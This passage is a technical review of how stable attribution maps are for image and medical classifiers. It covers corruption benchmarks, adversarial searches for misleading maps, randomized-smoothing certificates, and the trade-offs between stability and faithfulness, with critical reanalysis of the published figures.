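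Finding such images by adding noise can be wasteful. In one example, the network misclassified about half of the copies with uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% of those with uniform noise of up to 0.06. When the noise was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.04, the network classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly.

The researchers instead train a generative adversarial network (GAN) for each image. A GAN pairs a generator, which produces images from random numbers, with a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones. Here the "real" images are about 1,500 copies of the image under test, so the generator learns to produce near-copies. Extra terms in its training loss control the logit and keep the predicted class the same. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small colour photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

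They tested eight attribution methods on pairs of networks, one well trained and one that had seen the training data only once or twice.

| Dataset | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 84% | 57% |
| Chest X-rays | 95% | 77% |

The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks, but ordinary sensitivity did not. On CIFAR-10, for instance, ordinary sensitivity ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the badly trained one. The researchers conclude that their measure reflects the attribution method rather than the quality of the network.

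This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The definition does not rescale the maps, so a method that always produces small scores would have short distances between its maps and rank as stable on every network. That alone could keep the order the same across networks.

The limit on the logit, δ, is also loose. It is 5 in the illustrated examples, and a fall of 5 lowers a probability of 0.993 to about 0.5 if the other logits stay the same. The researchers deliberately chose a high limit and rely on the class condition to exclude unsuitable images, so the test may be little stricter than requiring the class to stay the same. The definition allows the logit to change by at most δ, but the printed loss term is zero only when the logit has fallen by at least δ. This may be a misprint, since the images they show stay within the limit.

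### A benchmark with everyday corruptions

Noise is only one of the things that happen to images in practice. Cameras tilt, lighting changes and software compresses files. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) built the *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* to cover such cases. They applied five perturbations to about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects:

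- rotation by 15 degrees
- a sideways shift of 20 pixels
- a 50% increase in brightness
- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1
- JPEG compression at quality 40

They explained the predictions of three convolutional networks and a vision transformer with four attribution methods, which required about 6.4 million maps. They kept only pairs of images with the same predicted class and called the share kept retention. For each pair, they computed SSIM, rank correlation and the overlap of the top 100 values, then averaged the three into a composite score. The table gives their means for ImageNet.

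| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation (rescaled) | Top-100 overlap | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Grad-CAM ranked first on all three datasets. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its coarse 7-by-7 maps smooth out small local changes.

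The Suite rescales rank correlations from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], so unrelated maps score 0.5. The composites in the table are plain averages of the other three columns, which implies that the printed correlations are already rescaled. If so, the ordinary correlation is 0.93 for Grad-CAM but only about 0.21 for Integrated Gradients. A correlation of 0.21 is weak, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe the order of importance under Integrated Gradients as preserved.

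An overlap of 0.314 corresponds to roughly 48 shared values out of 100, and an overlap of 0.060 to about 11. Grad-CAM's result is less alarming than it looks because the test is extremely narrow. It compares only the top 100 of each map's 150,528 values, and each pixel has three values. If Grad-CAM gives all three the same score, the top 100 cover only about 33 pixels, while a single cell of its coarse map covers 1,024 pixels after enlargement. The peak can then move by a few pixels within one cell and lose most of its overlap, although a person would see the same highlighted region.

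Rotation and shifting cause a more basic problem, because a map that follows the object perfectly moves with it. A 15-degree rotation moves a point by 13 pixels if it lies 50 pixels from the centre, and the Suite's procedure does not include rotating the map back before the comparison. A perfect map would therefore lose points, while a useless map that always marks the centre of the image would lose almost none.

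### How far the Suite's numbers can be trusted

Hardly any image kept its predicted class under three of the five perturbations. The table shows retention rates averaged over the four networks in the supplement to the *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*.

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 35% | 55% | 58% |
| Noise | 20% | 71% | 76% |
| Shift | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
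| Brightness | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| JPEG compression | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3% |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar blame the loss under shifting on the black strip at the edge of the image. But rotation also leaves black corners, and over half of the ImageNet predictions stayed the same under it. It is also hard to believe that moderate JPEG compression changes more than 99.9% of predictions by networks that keep 71% of them under strong noise. An error in preparing the images seems a more likely cause.

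The retention figures in the main paper contradict each other. It reports an average of 63.3% for ImageNet over all networks and perturbations. But the highest retention it reports on any dataset is 88.1% for rotation, 0.6% for shifting, 9.0% for brightness, 94.4% for noise and 11.7% for JPEG, so no dataset could average more than 40.8%. The error seems to come from averaging only rotation and noise, which gives 63.3% for ImageNet in the supplement. The ImageNet average over all five perturbations is about 25%. The main paper's average of 30.9% for rotation is also too low, because it counts ImageNet as zero. The supplement's figures give 49%.

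The stability scores have similar problems. The main text gives Grad-CAM a composite on ImageNet of 0.790 for the worst network and 0.829 for the best, so its average cannot be 0.722. The supplement's figures average to 0.81 for Grad-CAM, 0.53 for Integrated Gradients and 0.42 for LIME. These averages weight every perturbation equally, although a retention below 0.1% leaves fewer than 40 of the 40,000 ImageNet images, but the main text states that every condition has at least 553 pairs.

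Rotation and noise are the only perturbations with enough ImageNet pairs to rely on. The composites for these two, averaged over the four networks, are:

| Method | Rotation | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Grad-CAM's lead holds up, so it is probably the Suite's most reliable result. The claim that rotation always disturbs maps more than noise is false on CIFAR-10, where Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP were both less stable under noise than under rotation for three of the four networks.

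The COCO results are harder to interpret. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced the last layer of each network with a new one for COCO's 80 categories but did not train the networks on COCO. If the new layer kept its random starting weights, the maps explained arbitrary class predictions.

Each perturbation was also tested at only one strength. A rotation of 5 degrees might leave the maps nearly unchanged, and a smaller shift might keep enough predictions for a fair test. The filter affects comparisons between networks. Under rotation, the transformer kept 36% of its ImageNet predictions and ConvNeXt-Tiny kept 68%, so their scores come from different sets of images. Comparisons between attribution methods avoid this problem because all methods explain the same retained images.

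LIME's low score may be partly due to its random sampling. To separate this effect from that of the perturbation, researchers would have to run LIME twice on the original image and use the similarity of the two maps as a reference.

Grad-CAM's lead also depends on which methods it is compared with and how stability is measured. Kowsar and colleagues measured the largest change in the map under small noise, so lower scores are better. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.40, while a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which the Suite does not include, scored 0.15.

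### Natural and deliberate corruption of medical images

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the clinician's situation. The study used eight networks fine-tuned for skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. It applied eight attribution methods to the four convolutional networks and two others to the four transformers.

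For natural corruption, the researchers reduced the contrast, compressed the images as JPEGs or added speckle noise, a grainy pattern. For deliberate corruption, they searched for a change of at most 2/255 per pixel that lowers the scores of the originally top-ranked pixels without changing the predicted class. They ran this search on 100 images per method.

Besides distance and SSIM, they introduced a measure called agreement. To compute it, they smooth both maps slightly, rescale each so that its scores add up to 1, and subtract the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the maps from 1. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the skin photographs with speckle noise.

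| Network and method | Agreement (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Grad-CAM++ | 0.83 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.11 | 25.3 ± 12.9 |
| ResNet50, SmoothGrad | 0.75 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.15 | 9.6 ± 2.4 |
| ViT, LibraGrad | 0.80 ± 0.14 | 0.45 ± 0.16 | 69.4 ± 25.5 |
| ViT, AttnLRP | 0.55 ± 0.09 | 0.72 ± 0.11 | 11.8 ± 2.4 |

For both networks, which method is more stable depends on the measure. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, does better than SmoothGrad on agreement and SSIM but worse on distance, possibly because it highlights broad regions, so more pixels have large scores that can change. Repetto and colleagues recommend using several measures and choosing according to whether the general region or the exact pixels matter.

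Two maps can contradict each other and still have high agreement. If one map gives every pixel in the left half of an image three times the score of every pixel in the right half, and the other does the reverse, their agreement is still about 0.81. Repetto and colleagues found that plain gradient maps kept an agreement of 0.75 on the skin photographs under attack, while their SSIM fell to 0.29. They take this as a sign that the overall structure often survives, but 0.75 does not show that without a baseline for unrelated maps.

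They also conclude that SmoothGrad is the most robust method for convolutional networks, but its SSIM hardly depends on how the image was altered. For ResNet50 on the skin photographs, it is 0.62 under attack and with reduced contrast, and 0.61 with JPEG compression and speckle noise. For ConvNeXt, all four values are 0.81 or 0.82. Unless the researchers fixed SmoothGrad's random numbers, much of the difference between its maps may come from the method's own noise. Running it twice on an uncorrupted image would show whether it does. If it does, SmoothGrad may be even less sensitive to corruption than the scores suggest, though a clinician would still see a different map each time.

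### What the averages hide

Researchers usually summarise stability by averaging the similarity over all images, which Dembinsky and colleagues call the most natural approach. As in deletion tests, the average can hide large differences between images. When VGG16 was tested on chest X-rays with speckle noise, Grad-CAM had a mean SSIM of 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.31. Values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.29, so the mean is a poor guide to the stability of any one X-ray's map. The mean and standard deviation would be the same if half of the maps had an SSIM of 0.82 and the other half 0.20.

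On the same dataset, the gradient multiplied by the input had the same mean of 0.51 for DenseNet121 with reduced contrast, but a standard deviation of only 0.12. A doctor could expect nearly all of these maps to change moderately, whereas Grad-CAM's may range from almost unchanged to unrecognisable.

Changed predictions could explain part of Grad-CAM's spread. Repetto and colleagues do not describe excluding images whose predicted class changed under natural corruption. Speckle noise lowered VGG16's accuracy on the X-rays from 95% to 66%, so the prediction must have changed for at least 29% of them. For those X-rays, the map may explain "normal" before the corruption and "pneumonia" after it. Reporting them separately from the rest would show whether the maps are unstable when the prediction stays the same.

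The deliberate attacks did keep the predicted class, but SSIM still varied widely between images in some cases. For ConvNeXt on the skin photographs, Grad-CAM++ had a mean SSIM of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.34. For example, 100 images would give these figures if 69 had an SSIM of 0 and 31 had an SSIM of 0.73. The attack may therefore have changed most maps severely and left a minority largely intact, and a patient's image could belong to either group.

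The Suite's published tables do not give the spread across images, but Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar have released the scores for each image, so anyone can calculate how often a map changed substantially.

A clinician can judge the stability of one electrocardiogram's map without a dataset average. A technician could make 50 copies of the recording with noise typical of the device, discard those that change the diagnosis or shift its logit by more than a small preset limit, and compare the remaining maps with the original. If many copies change the diagnosis, the prediction itself is fragile, and the clinician should know this before looking at any map. If all 50 copies keep the diagnosis and highlight the same heartbeats, the formula for zero failures gives an upper 95% limit of about 6% on how often such noise would change the map. A rarer kind of noise could still change it, and finding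 that noise requires a deliberate search.

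## Can the worst case for one input be found or ruled out?

A deliberate search can find small changes to an input that alter its attribution map far more than random noise does. If the search finds nothing, such a change may still exist, and only a mathematical guarantee can rule it out. The guarantees available so far either cover only very small changes or are too loose to be of much use.

### Why random copies miss rare failures

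Suppose one in 210,000 small changes to an electrocardiogram produces a misleading attribution map. If a technician makes 50 copies with random small changes, the chance that at least one reveals the problem is about 1 in 4,200.

Such changes can exist even where the model's output is steady, because many maps depend on the gradient of the output. For example, a model with one feature might compute x + 0.001 × sin(1000x). The second term never moves the output by more than 0.001, but it makes the gradient 1 + cos(1000x). Moving x by about 0.003 can therefore take the gradient from 0 to 2 while barely changing the prediction.

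Random noise is also a poor way to find the most damaging change when the input has many values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attribution score depends linearly on them, a random pattern of changes typically moves the score only 1/√150,528, or about 1/388, as much as the most damaging pattern of the same total size.

### Two measures of the worst case

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure the worst case with the local Lipschitz estimate. It compares the map of an input x with the map of every input x′ within a distance ε, and takes the largest change in the map per unit of change in the input:

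local Lipschitz estimate = max of ‖map(x) − map(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map within a radius r:

maximum sensitivity = max of ‖map(x) − map(x′)‖

The classifier with two blood markers shows the difference. Its correct map puts a weight of 1 on marker A when the heart rate is below 100 and on marker B when it is 100 or higher, so the two maps are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. The table uses a radius of 1 for both measures.

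| Heart rate | Change needed to switch the map | Local Lipschitz estimate | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 14.1 | 1.41 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 141 | 1.41 |
| 99.999 | 0.001 | 1,414 | 1.41 |

The local Lipschitz estimate has no upper limit here. Yeh and colleagues point out that this can also happen with gradient maps of common neural networks, but that maximum sensitivity is always finite if the attribution scores are bounded.

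Dividing by a tiny distance also magnifies the noise in methods that draw random samples. If two runs of LIME on the same input give maps that are 0.05 apart, two inputs at a distance of 0.001 can produce a ratio of 50 from random sampling alone.

Nobody can check every x′, so researchers search for the worst one. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide where to look next. They allowed 200 maps per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. This search produced their bull mastiff photograph, whose map changed while the class probability barely moved. Yeh and colleagues instead drew random samples. Both methods give only a lower limit on the worst case, because a longer search might find something worse.

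### A search by artificial evolution

In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) developed a stronger search that needs only the model's outputs and the maps, so it works with any attribution method. They call a map misleading if the predicted class stays the same but the correlation between the new map and the original falls below 0.4. They also look for the opposite failure, in which the class changes but the correlation stays above 0.6. A user might then take the familiar map as support for a wrong prediction.

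Their search is a genetic algorithm. For the first kind of failure, it works as follows:

1. Create 1,000 slightly altered copies of the input.
2. Score each copy by how much its map differs from the original, with a negative score if the predicted class has changed.
3. Choose copies as parents, favouring those with high scores.
4. Combine pairs of parents by exchanging half of their values, then alter some values at random.
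5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 500 times.

Huang and colleagues compared this search with random sampling on 100 images from each of three datasets, using 500,000 samples per image for each method. The table shows the average maximum sensitivity each method found.

| Dataset | Random sampling | Genetic algorithm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 15.2 | 36.1 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 38.5 | 328.1 | 8.5 |
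| CelebA (faces) | 11.3 | 192.2 | 17.0 |

Half a million random samples therefore underestimated the worst case by a factor of at least 17 on the face images. The true factor may be larger, because the genetic algorithm also gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

### How likely is a misleading map?

The worst case alone does not show whether a failure is common. Huang and colleagues therefore also estimate the probability that a randomly perturbed copy of the input gets a misleading map. Ordinary sampling would be impractical for very rare failures, since estimating a probability of one in a billion requires billions of samples.

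They use subset simulation, a technique from reliability engineering that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with random copies and keeps the 10% whose maps changed most. From these, it takes many small random steps to produce a full set of new copies whose maps changed at least as much. It then keeps the top 10% again and repeats the process until the maps count as misleading. If this takes five rounds, the probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

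The next table covers failures in which the class stays the same. The probabilities are geometric means over ten images, and the last two columns give the number of samples needed for equal accuracy.

| Dataset | Probability of a misleading map | Subset simulation | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 in 210,000 | 15,000 | 11 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| CelebA | 1 in 45 trillion | 35,000 | 930 trillion |

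The sample counts for subset simulation leave out most of the attribution maps it has to compute. The totals imply 2,500 copies per round, and Huang and colleagues recommend 250 small steps for each copy, with a new map at every step. On MNIST, this comes to about 3 million maps, and random sampling would need roughly four times as many. On CelebA, random sampling would still need more than a hundred million times as many maps as subset simulation.

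The CIFAR-10 result shows that misleading maps are not always rare. In another experiment with 100 CIFAR-10 images, though, the typical probability of a misleading map was about 8 in a billion. The choice of images or attribution method could explain the difference. A geometric mean can also be tiny even when one image has a high probability. If one image has a probability of 10% and another of 10⁻²⁰, their geometric mean is about 3 in 100 billion, although the first image's map fails on about one copy in ten.

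Even an extremely rare failure can be easy for a search to find. For an ordinary network on 100 CelebA images, the typical probability of a failure was about 4 in 10 billion, but the genetic algorithm found altered images whose maps had an average correlation of only 0.08 with the original maps. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to cause mistakes, raised this worst-case correlation to 0.55, but it reduced the network's accuracy and requires retraining.

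Huang and colleagues also ranked attribution methods on 100 MNIST images. When the class stayed the same, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were the most robust, while Guided Backpropagation and the gradient multiplied by the input did badly on both the worst case and the probability of failure. For the opposite failure, all methods performed about equally, though layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction's score back through the network layer by layer, did slightly better.

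### Certifying a map pixel by pixel

Ruling out a bad case requires a guarantee that covers every change to the input up to a certain size. Randomized smoothing, first developed for predictions, provides one by averaging over many noisy copies of the input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the method works with any classifier and scales better to large models and datasets than exact verification does.

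Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply it to attribution maps:

1. Choose a percentage K and turn each map into a mask, with 1 for the top K% of pixels ("important") and 0 for the rest ("unimportant").
2. Make 100 copies of the image with normally distributed noise, using a standard deviation σ of 0.15, and compute a mask for each.
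3. Count how many masks label each pixel important and how many label it unimportant.
4. Test whether the more common label would win more than a share τ of the votes if there were infinitely many copies. The default τ is 0.75, with an error rate of 0.001.
5. If the pixel passes the test, certify its label within a radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674, R is 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10.

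The guarantee holds because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the distribution of its noisy copies, so the old and new distributions largely overlap. If a label gets more than 75% of the votes under the original distribution, a shift of up to 0.10 cannot reduce its share to less than half.

Suppose a pixel is among the top 50% in 97 of the 100 masks. If its true share were only 75%, the chance of 97 or more would be about 2 in a billion. This is far below the threshold of 0.001, so the method certifies the pixel as important. Another pixel is among the top 50% in 85 masks. That is also more than 75%, but the chance of 85 or more would be 1.1% if the true share were 75%. This is above the threshold, so the method abstains.

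A single pixel needs at least 89 votes to pass. A guarantee for the whole image at once requires a stricter threshold, because a 224 by 224 image involves 50,176 tests. Dividing the error rate by this number raises the threshold to 96 votes per pixel.

Raising τ to 0.95 would increase the radius to 0.25, but Anani and colleagues could then certify no pixels with 100 copies. If the true share were 95%, all 100 votes would agree with a probability of 0.6%, which is too high for even a unanimous vote to pass the test. Certifying one pixel would take at least 135 copies.

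### Which maps get certified

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers and 100 confidently classified photographs. For maps computed at the input pixels, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels on ResNet-18, followed by LRP. The share was close to 0% for the other methods that pass signals back through the network, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Shares were generally higher for maps computed at the network's last layer and then enlarged. Among these, Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM did better than the other Grad-CAM-family methods.

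RISE's result requires 600,000 runs of the classifier for one photograph, because each of the 100 noisy copies needs its own map, and each map uses 6,000 randomly masked images.

The share of certified pixels includes those certified as unimportant. With K at 5%, a map could have most of its pixels certified but none certified as important, so it is better to look at the two labels separately.

A high share also does not mean the map is right. At the last layer of ResNet-18, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation had very high shares because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. When Anani and colleagues arranged four photographs in a square and checked whether the certified pixels lay on the photograph of the target class, these two methods did about as well as chance.

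### How much a certificate covers

The certificate applies to the mask chosen by a vote across noisy copies of the image. The ordinary map of the unaltered image, which is what most users see, has no guarantee and may still change sharply.

The radius is also very small. It limits the total size of the change, measured as Euclidean distance over all 150,528 values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, a radius of 0.10 means each value can change by about 0.00026, a fifteenth of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The random noise in the *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, with a standard deviation of 0.15, has a total size of about 58, nearly 600 times the radius.

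For an electrocardiogram of 5,000 values, device noise with a standard deviation of s has a total size of about 71s. Certifying a map against changes of that size with τ at 0.75 would require smoothing with noise about 105 times as strong as the device's own, which would probably hide the heartbeats. The 50 random copies are therefore the more useful test for ordinary device noise. The certificate covers only much smaller changes, but it includes every change of that size, even deliberate ones.

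### Bounds based on the model's smoothness

Other guarantees bound how much the whole map can change. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves such a bound for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME. The bound grows with the model's largest gradient, shrinks as the smoothing noise increases, and does not depend on the number of features. Like the pixel certificate, it applies to a smoothed map.

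Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive bounds for methods that remove features and observe the output, without requiring any smoothing. For Shapley values with a fixed baseline, the bound is

‖map(x) − map(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d × L × ‖x − x′‖

Here d is the number of features and L is the model's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in the input. For RISE, √d replaces 2√d.

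One of their examples is a logistic regression with four features and weights of 5, 0, 3 and 1. Its L is √35 / 4 ≈ 1.48, so the map can move by at most 4 × 1.48 ≈ 5.9 times the change in the input. A change of 0.1 could move the map by up to 0.59. This is not very reassuring, because the attribution scores add up to a difference between two probabilities, which is at most 1 in size.

The bound is even looser with more features. In a linear model, the Shapley values change by at most L times the change in the input, so the bound is too high by a factor of at least 2√d, which is 28 for an image divided into 196 patches.

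The bound also depends on how the method removes features. Some methods replace the removed features with values that are likely given the remaining ones. The map can then change faster, because a small change in one feature may alter which values are likely for the others. In an experiment with two perfectly correlated features, the theoretical bound for such methods was infinite, although the observed changes were moderate.

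Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative, and L takes a lot of computation to find for realistic networks. The theory still suggests that training models to have a smaller L could help. When the researchers did this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the maps became more stable on wine-quality data, handwritten digits and photographs. On one of the photograph datasets, however, strong weight decay reduced the classifier's accuracy.

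### Guarantees for selected features

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give a guarantee about the prediction instead of the attribution map. They keep only the highest-ranked features, hide the rest, and check whether the prediction stays the same when some of the hidden features are revealed. In one photograph, the patches LIME selected were enough for a vision transformer to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

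An explanation is hard-stable at radius r if adding up to r features never changes the prediction. With 196 patches and the top 49 selected, checking every addition of up to three patches takes about 530,000 runs of the model, and checking up to five takes about 553 million. An earlier method avoids this search by smoothing the classifier, but its guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. If smoothing keeps each patch with a probability of 25%, the guarantee covers at most two added patches, and accuracy falls considerably.

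Jin and colleagues therefore propose soft stability, the share of all such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate it from random additions. To be within ε of the true share with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, 150 are enough, however many patches the image has. In their tests on images, the selections by LIME and SHAP were more stable than those by gradient-based methods, while the differences were less clear on short texts.

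They also use sampling to certify hard stability, but sampling can't rule out that some addition would change the prediction. If 299 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, the formula for zero failures shows only that fewer than 1% of additions would change it, with 95% confidence.

For an electrocardiogram, the method would test whether the highlighted heartbeats still lead to the same diagnosis when the model also receives some of the others.

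## Do maps that stay stable also do better in deletion tests?

Attribution methods with more stable maps often do better in deletion tests, at least on average over a dataset, but neither property guarantees the other. The clinician wants to know whether a map that stays stable across 50 noisy copies of an electrocardiogram is more likely to show what the model used, and the published averages don't establish this.

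### Neither property implies the other

The invented classifier uses two blood markers, switching from marker A to marker B at a heart rate of 100. Its maps can show all four combinations of the two properties. The table compares the maps before and after a tiny rise in one patient's heart rate.

| Heart rate | Map puts all its weight on | Distance between the maps | Score drop |
|---|---|---|---|
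| 99.9 to 100.1 | the marker in use | 1.41 | 0.89 |
| 99.9 to 100.1 | the idle marker | 1.41 | 0 |
| 99.9 to 100.1 | the admission number | 0 | 0 |
| 70.0 to 70.2 | the marker in use | 0 | 0.89 |

The first and last rows show the same correct method, which has the same deletion result for both patients. Its map is stable only for the patient whose heart rate is far from the threshold. Discarding every unstable map would remove the correct explanation for the first patient and keep the useless map based on the admission number.

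Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant map has the best possible maximum sensitivity. A stability score therefore means little without a measure of faithfulness.

### What averaging over noisy copies does

The usual way to stabilise a map is to compute it for many noisy copies of the input and average the results, as SmoothGrad does with the gradient. This can also make the map more faithful. For example, the gradient of the model x + 0.001 × sin(1000x) swings between 0 and 2, but setting x to zero lowers the output by almost exactly x, or 1 per unit of x. Averaging the gradient over noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives almost exactly 1 everywhere, so the average is stable and predicts the effect of removing the feature better than the gradient itself.

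The classifier with two markers switches from one to the other at a heart rate of 100, so averaging blurs a real change in the map. Suppose the noise in the heart rate has a standard deviation of 2 beats per minute. At a heart rate of 99.9, 52% of the noisy copies fall below 100, so the average map gives marker A a weight of 0.52 and marker B 0.48. At 100.1, the weights are reversed. Averaging reduces the distance between the two maps from 1.41 to 0.06, but each map now gives nearly half the weight to a marker that has no effect at that heart rate.

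A deletion test would not detect this blurring if the average were exact, because the marker in use would still rank first. With only 50 noisy copies, however, the idle marker would rank first in about a third of the runs, and the score would then drop by 0 instead of 0.89.

Adding more noise generally allows SmoothGrad maps to be more stable. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that the upper limit on how fast a map can change is inversely proportional to the square of the noise level, so doubling the noise cuts the limit to a quarter. This result doesn't guarantee that the map stays informative.

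### Infidelity and sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues worked out when averaging helps both properties. Their measure of faithfulness, infidelity, compares the effect that a map predicts for a change to the input with the effect that the change actually has:

infidelity = average of (I · map − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here, I is the change, f is the model's output, and I · map is the sum of each feature's change times its attribution score. The average is over many changes, such as blanking out squares of an image. Unlike a deletion test, infidelity depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

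They prove that the infidelity of the smoothed map is at most

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the unsmoothed maps around the input. C₁ is small if the model behaves almost the same way at neighbouring inputs while their maps are well off the mark. C₂ is the share of the error that remains after averaging. It is never above 1, and it is small if some neighbouring maps predict too large an effect and others too small a one, so that their errors cancel. If C₁ is 0.01 and C₂ is 0.4, smoothing at least halves the infidelity. The paper states the condition as C₁ ≤ 1/√2, but the formula gives a usable limit only if C₁ is below 1/4, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

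The comparison is with the average over neighbouring inputs, so smoothing may not improve the map for a single input. If that map is already exact, as the correct map is at a heart rate of 99.9, smoothing can only make it worse.

Yeh and colleagues smoothed three gradient-based methods. They also tested "Square", a map computed to minimise infidelity when squares of the image are removed. Lower scores are better on both measures.

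| Method | MNIST, sensitivity | MNIST, infidelity | ImageNet, sensitivity | ImageNet, infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 0.26 | 1.72 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 2.38 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Guided Backpropagation, smoothed | 0.29 | 1.88 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
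| Square | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Smoothing roughly halved the sensitivity of every method in the table. Infidelity fell clearly on MNIST but hardly at all on ImageNet, even though stability improved at least as much there. Yeh and colleagues limit their claim of improved faithfulness to modest smoothing.

Square had the lowest infidelity on both datasets, but it was the most stable method on MNIST and the least stable on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two measures, calculated from the published averages, is 0.73 on MNIST, 0.37 on CIFAR-10 and −0.05 on ImageNet. A positive value means that the more stable methods also tend to be more faithful. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 values include KernelSHAP, which was tested on those two datasets. Without Square, the ImageNet value rises to 0.53, so the apparent lack of a link there depends on a single method.

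A small experiment by Yeh and colleagues suggests that a modest improvement in infidelity may not help users. They trained one network to recognise animals from a picture and another to rely on a caption beside it, then asked 16 people to tell from a map whether a network was using the picture or the caption. Smoothing the gradient lowered its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people using the smoothed map were right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. With the map that minimised infidelity, they were right 88% of the time. Each percentage comes from only 32 answers.

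Whether smoothing stabilises a map also depends on how the maps are compared. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) tested smoothed maps against deliberate attacks and found that smoothing did not always improve top-k overlap or rank correlation. It attributes the difference from earlier results to the earlier studies' use of Euclidean distance. Averaging scores with opposite signs makes them smaller, which reduces the distance between two maps even if the ranking of their scores changes as much as before.

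### When stability costs faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad has a trade-off between stability and faithfulness. They also show that explaining a robust model avoids this trade-off, because the stability of the maps then comes from the model.

The disagreement with Yeh and colleagues is largely about what faithfulness means. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, measure faithfulness by the distance between a map and the model's gradient, and point out that Tan and Tian's measure can amount to the same distance. By this definition the plain gradient is perfectly faithful, so smoothing can never make it more faithful. A map can be both perfectly faithful and perfectly stable only if the gradient is the same everywhere, as in a linear model.

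Even by this definition, making maps less faithful does not always make them more stable. Tadesse and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to simple functions with known gradients. On a sum of cubes, more noise made the maps less faithful but no more stable, and on a sum of exponentials it made them worse in both respects. The exact averages in the table show why (δ is the standard deviation of the noise).

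| Function of each feature | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Differences between maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3δ² | unchanged |
| eˣ | eˣ | eˣ × e^(δ²/2) | larger |
| sin x | cos x | cos x × e^(−δ²/2) | smaller |

Smoothing moves the gradient further from the true one in all three cases, but makes it more stable only for the sine function. A deletion test would show no difference, because adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the order of the features unchanged.

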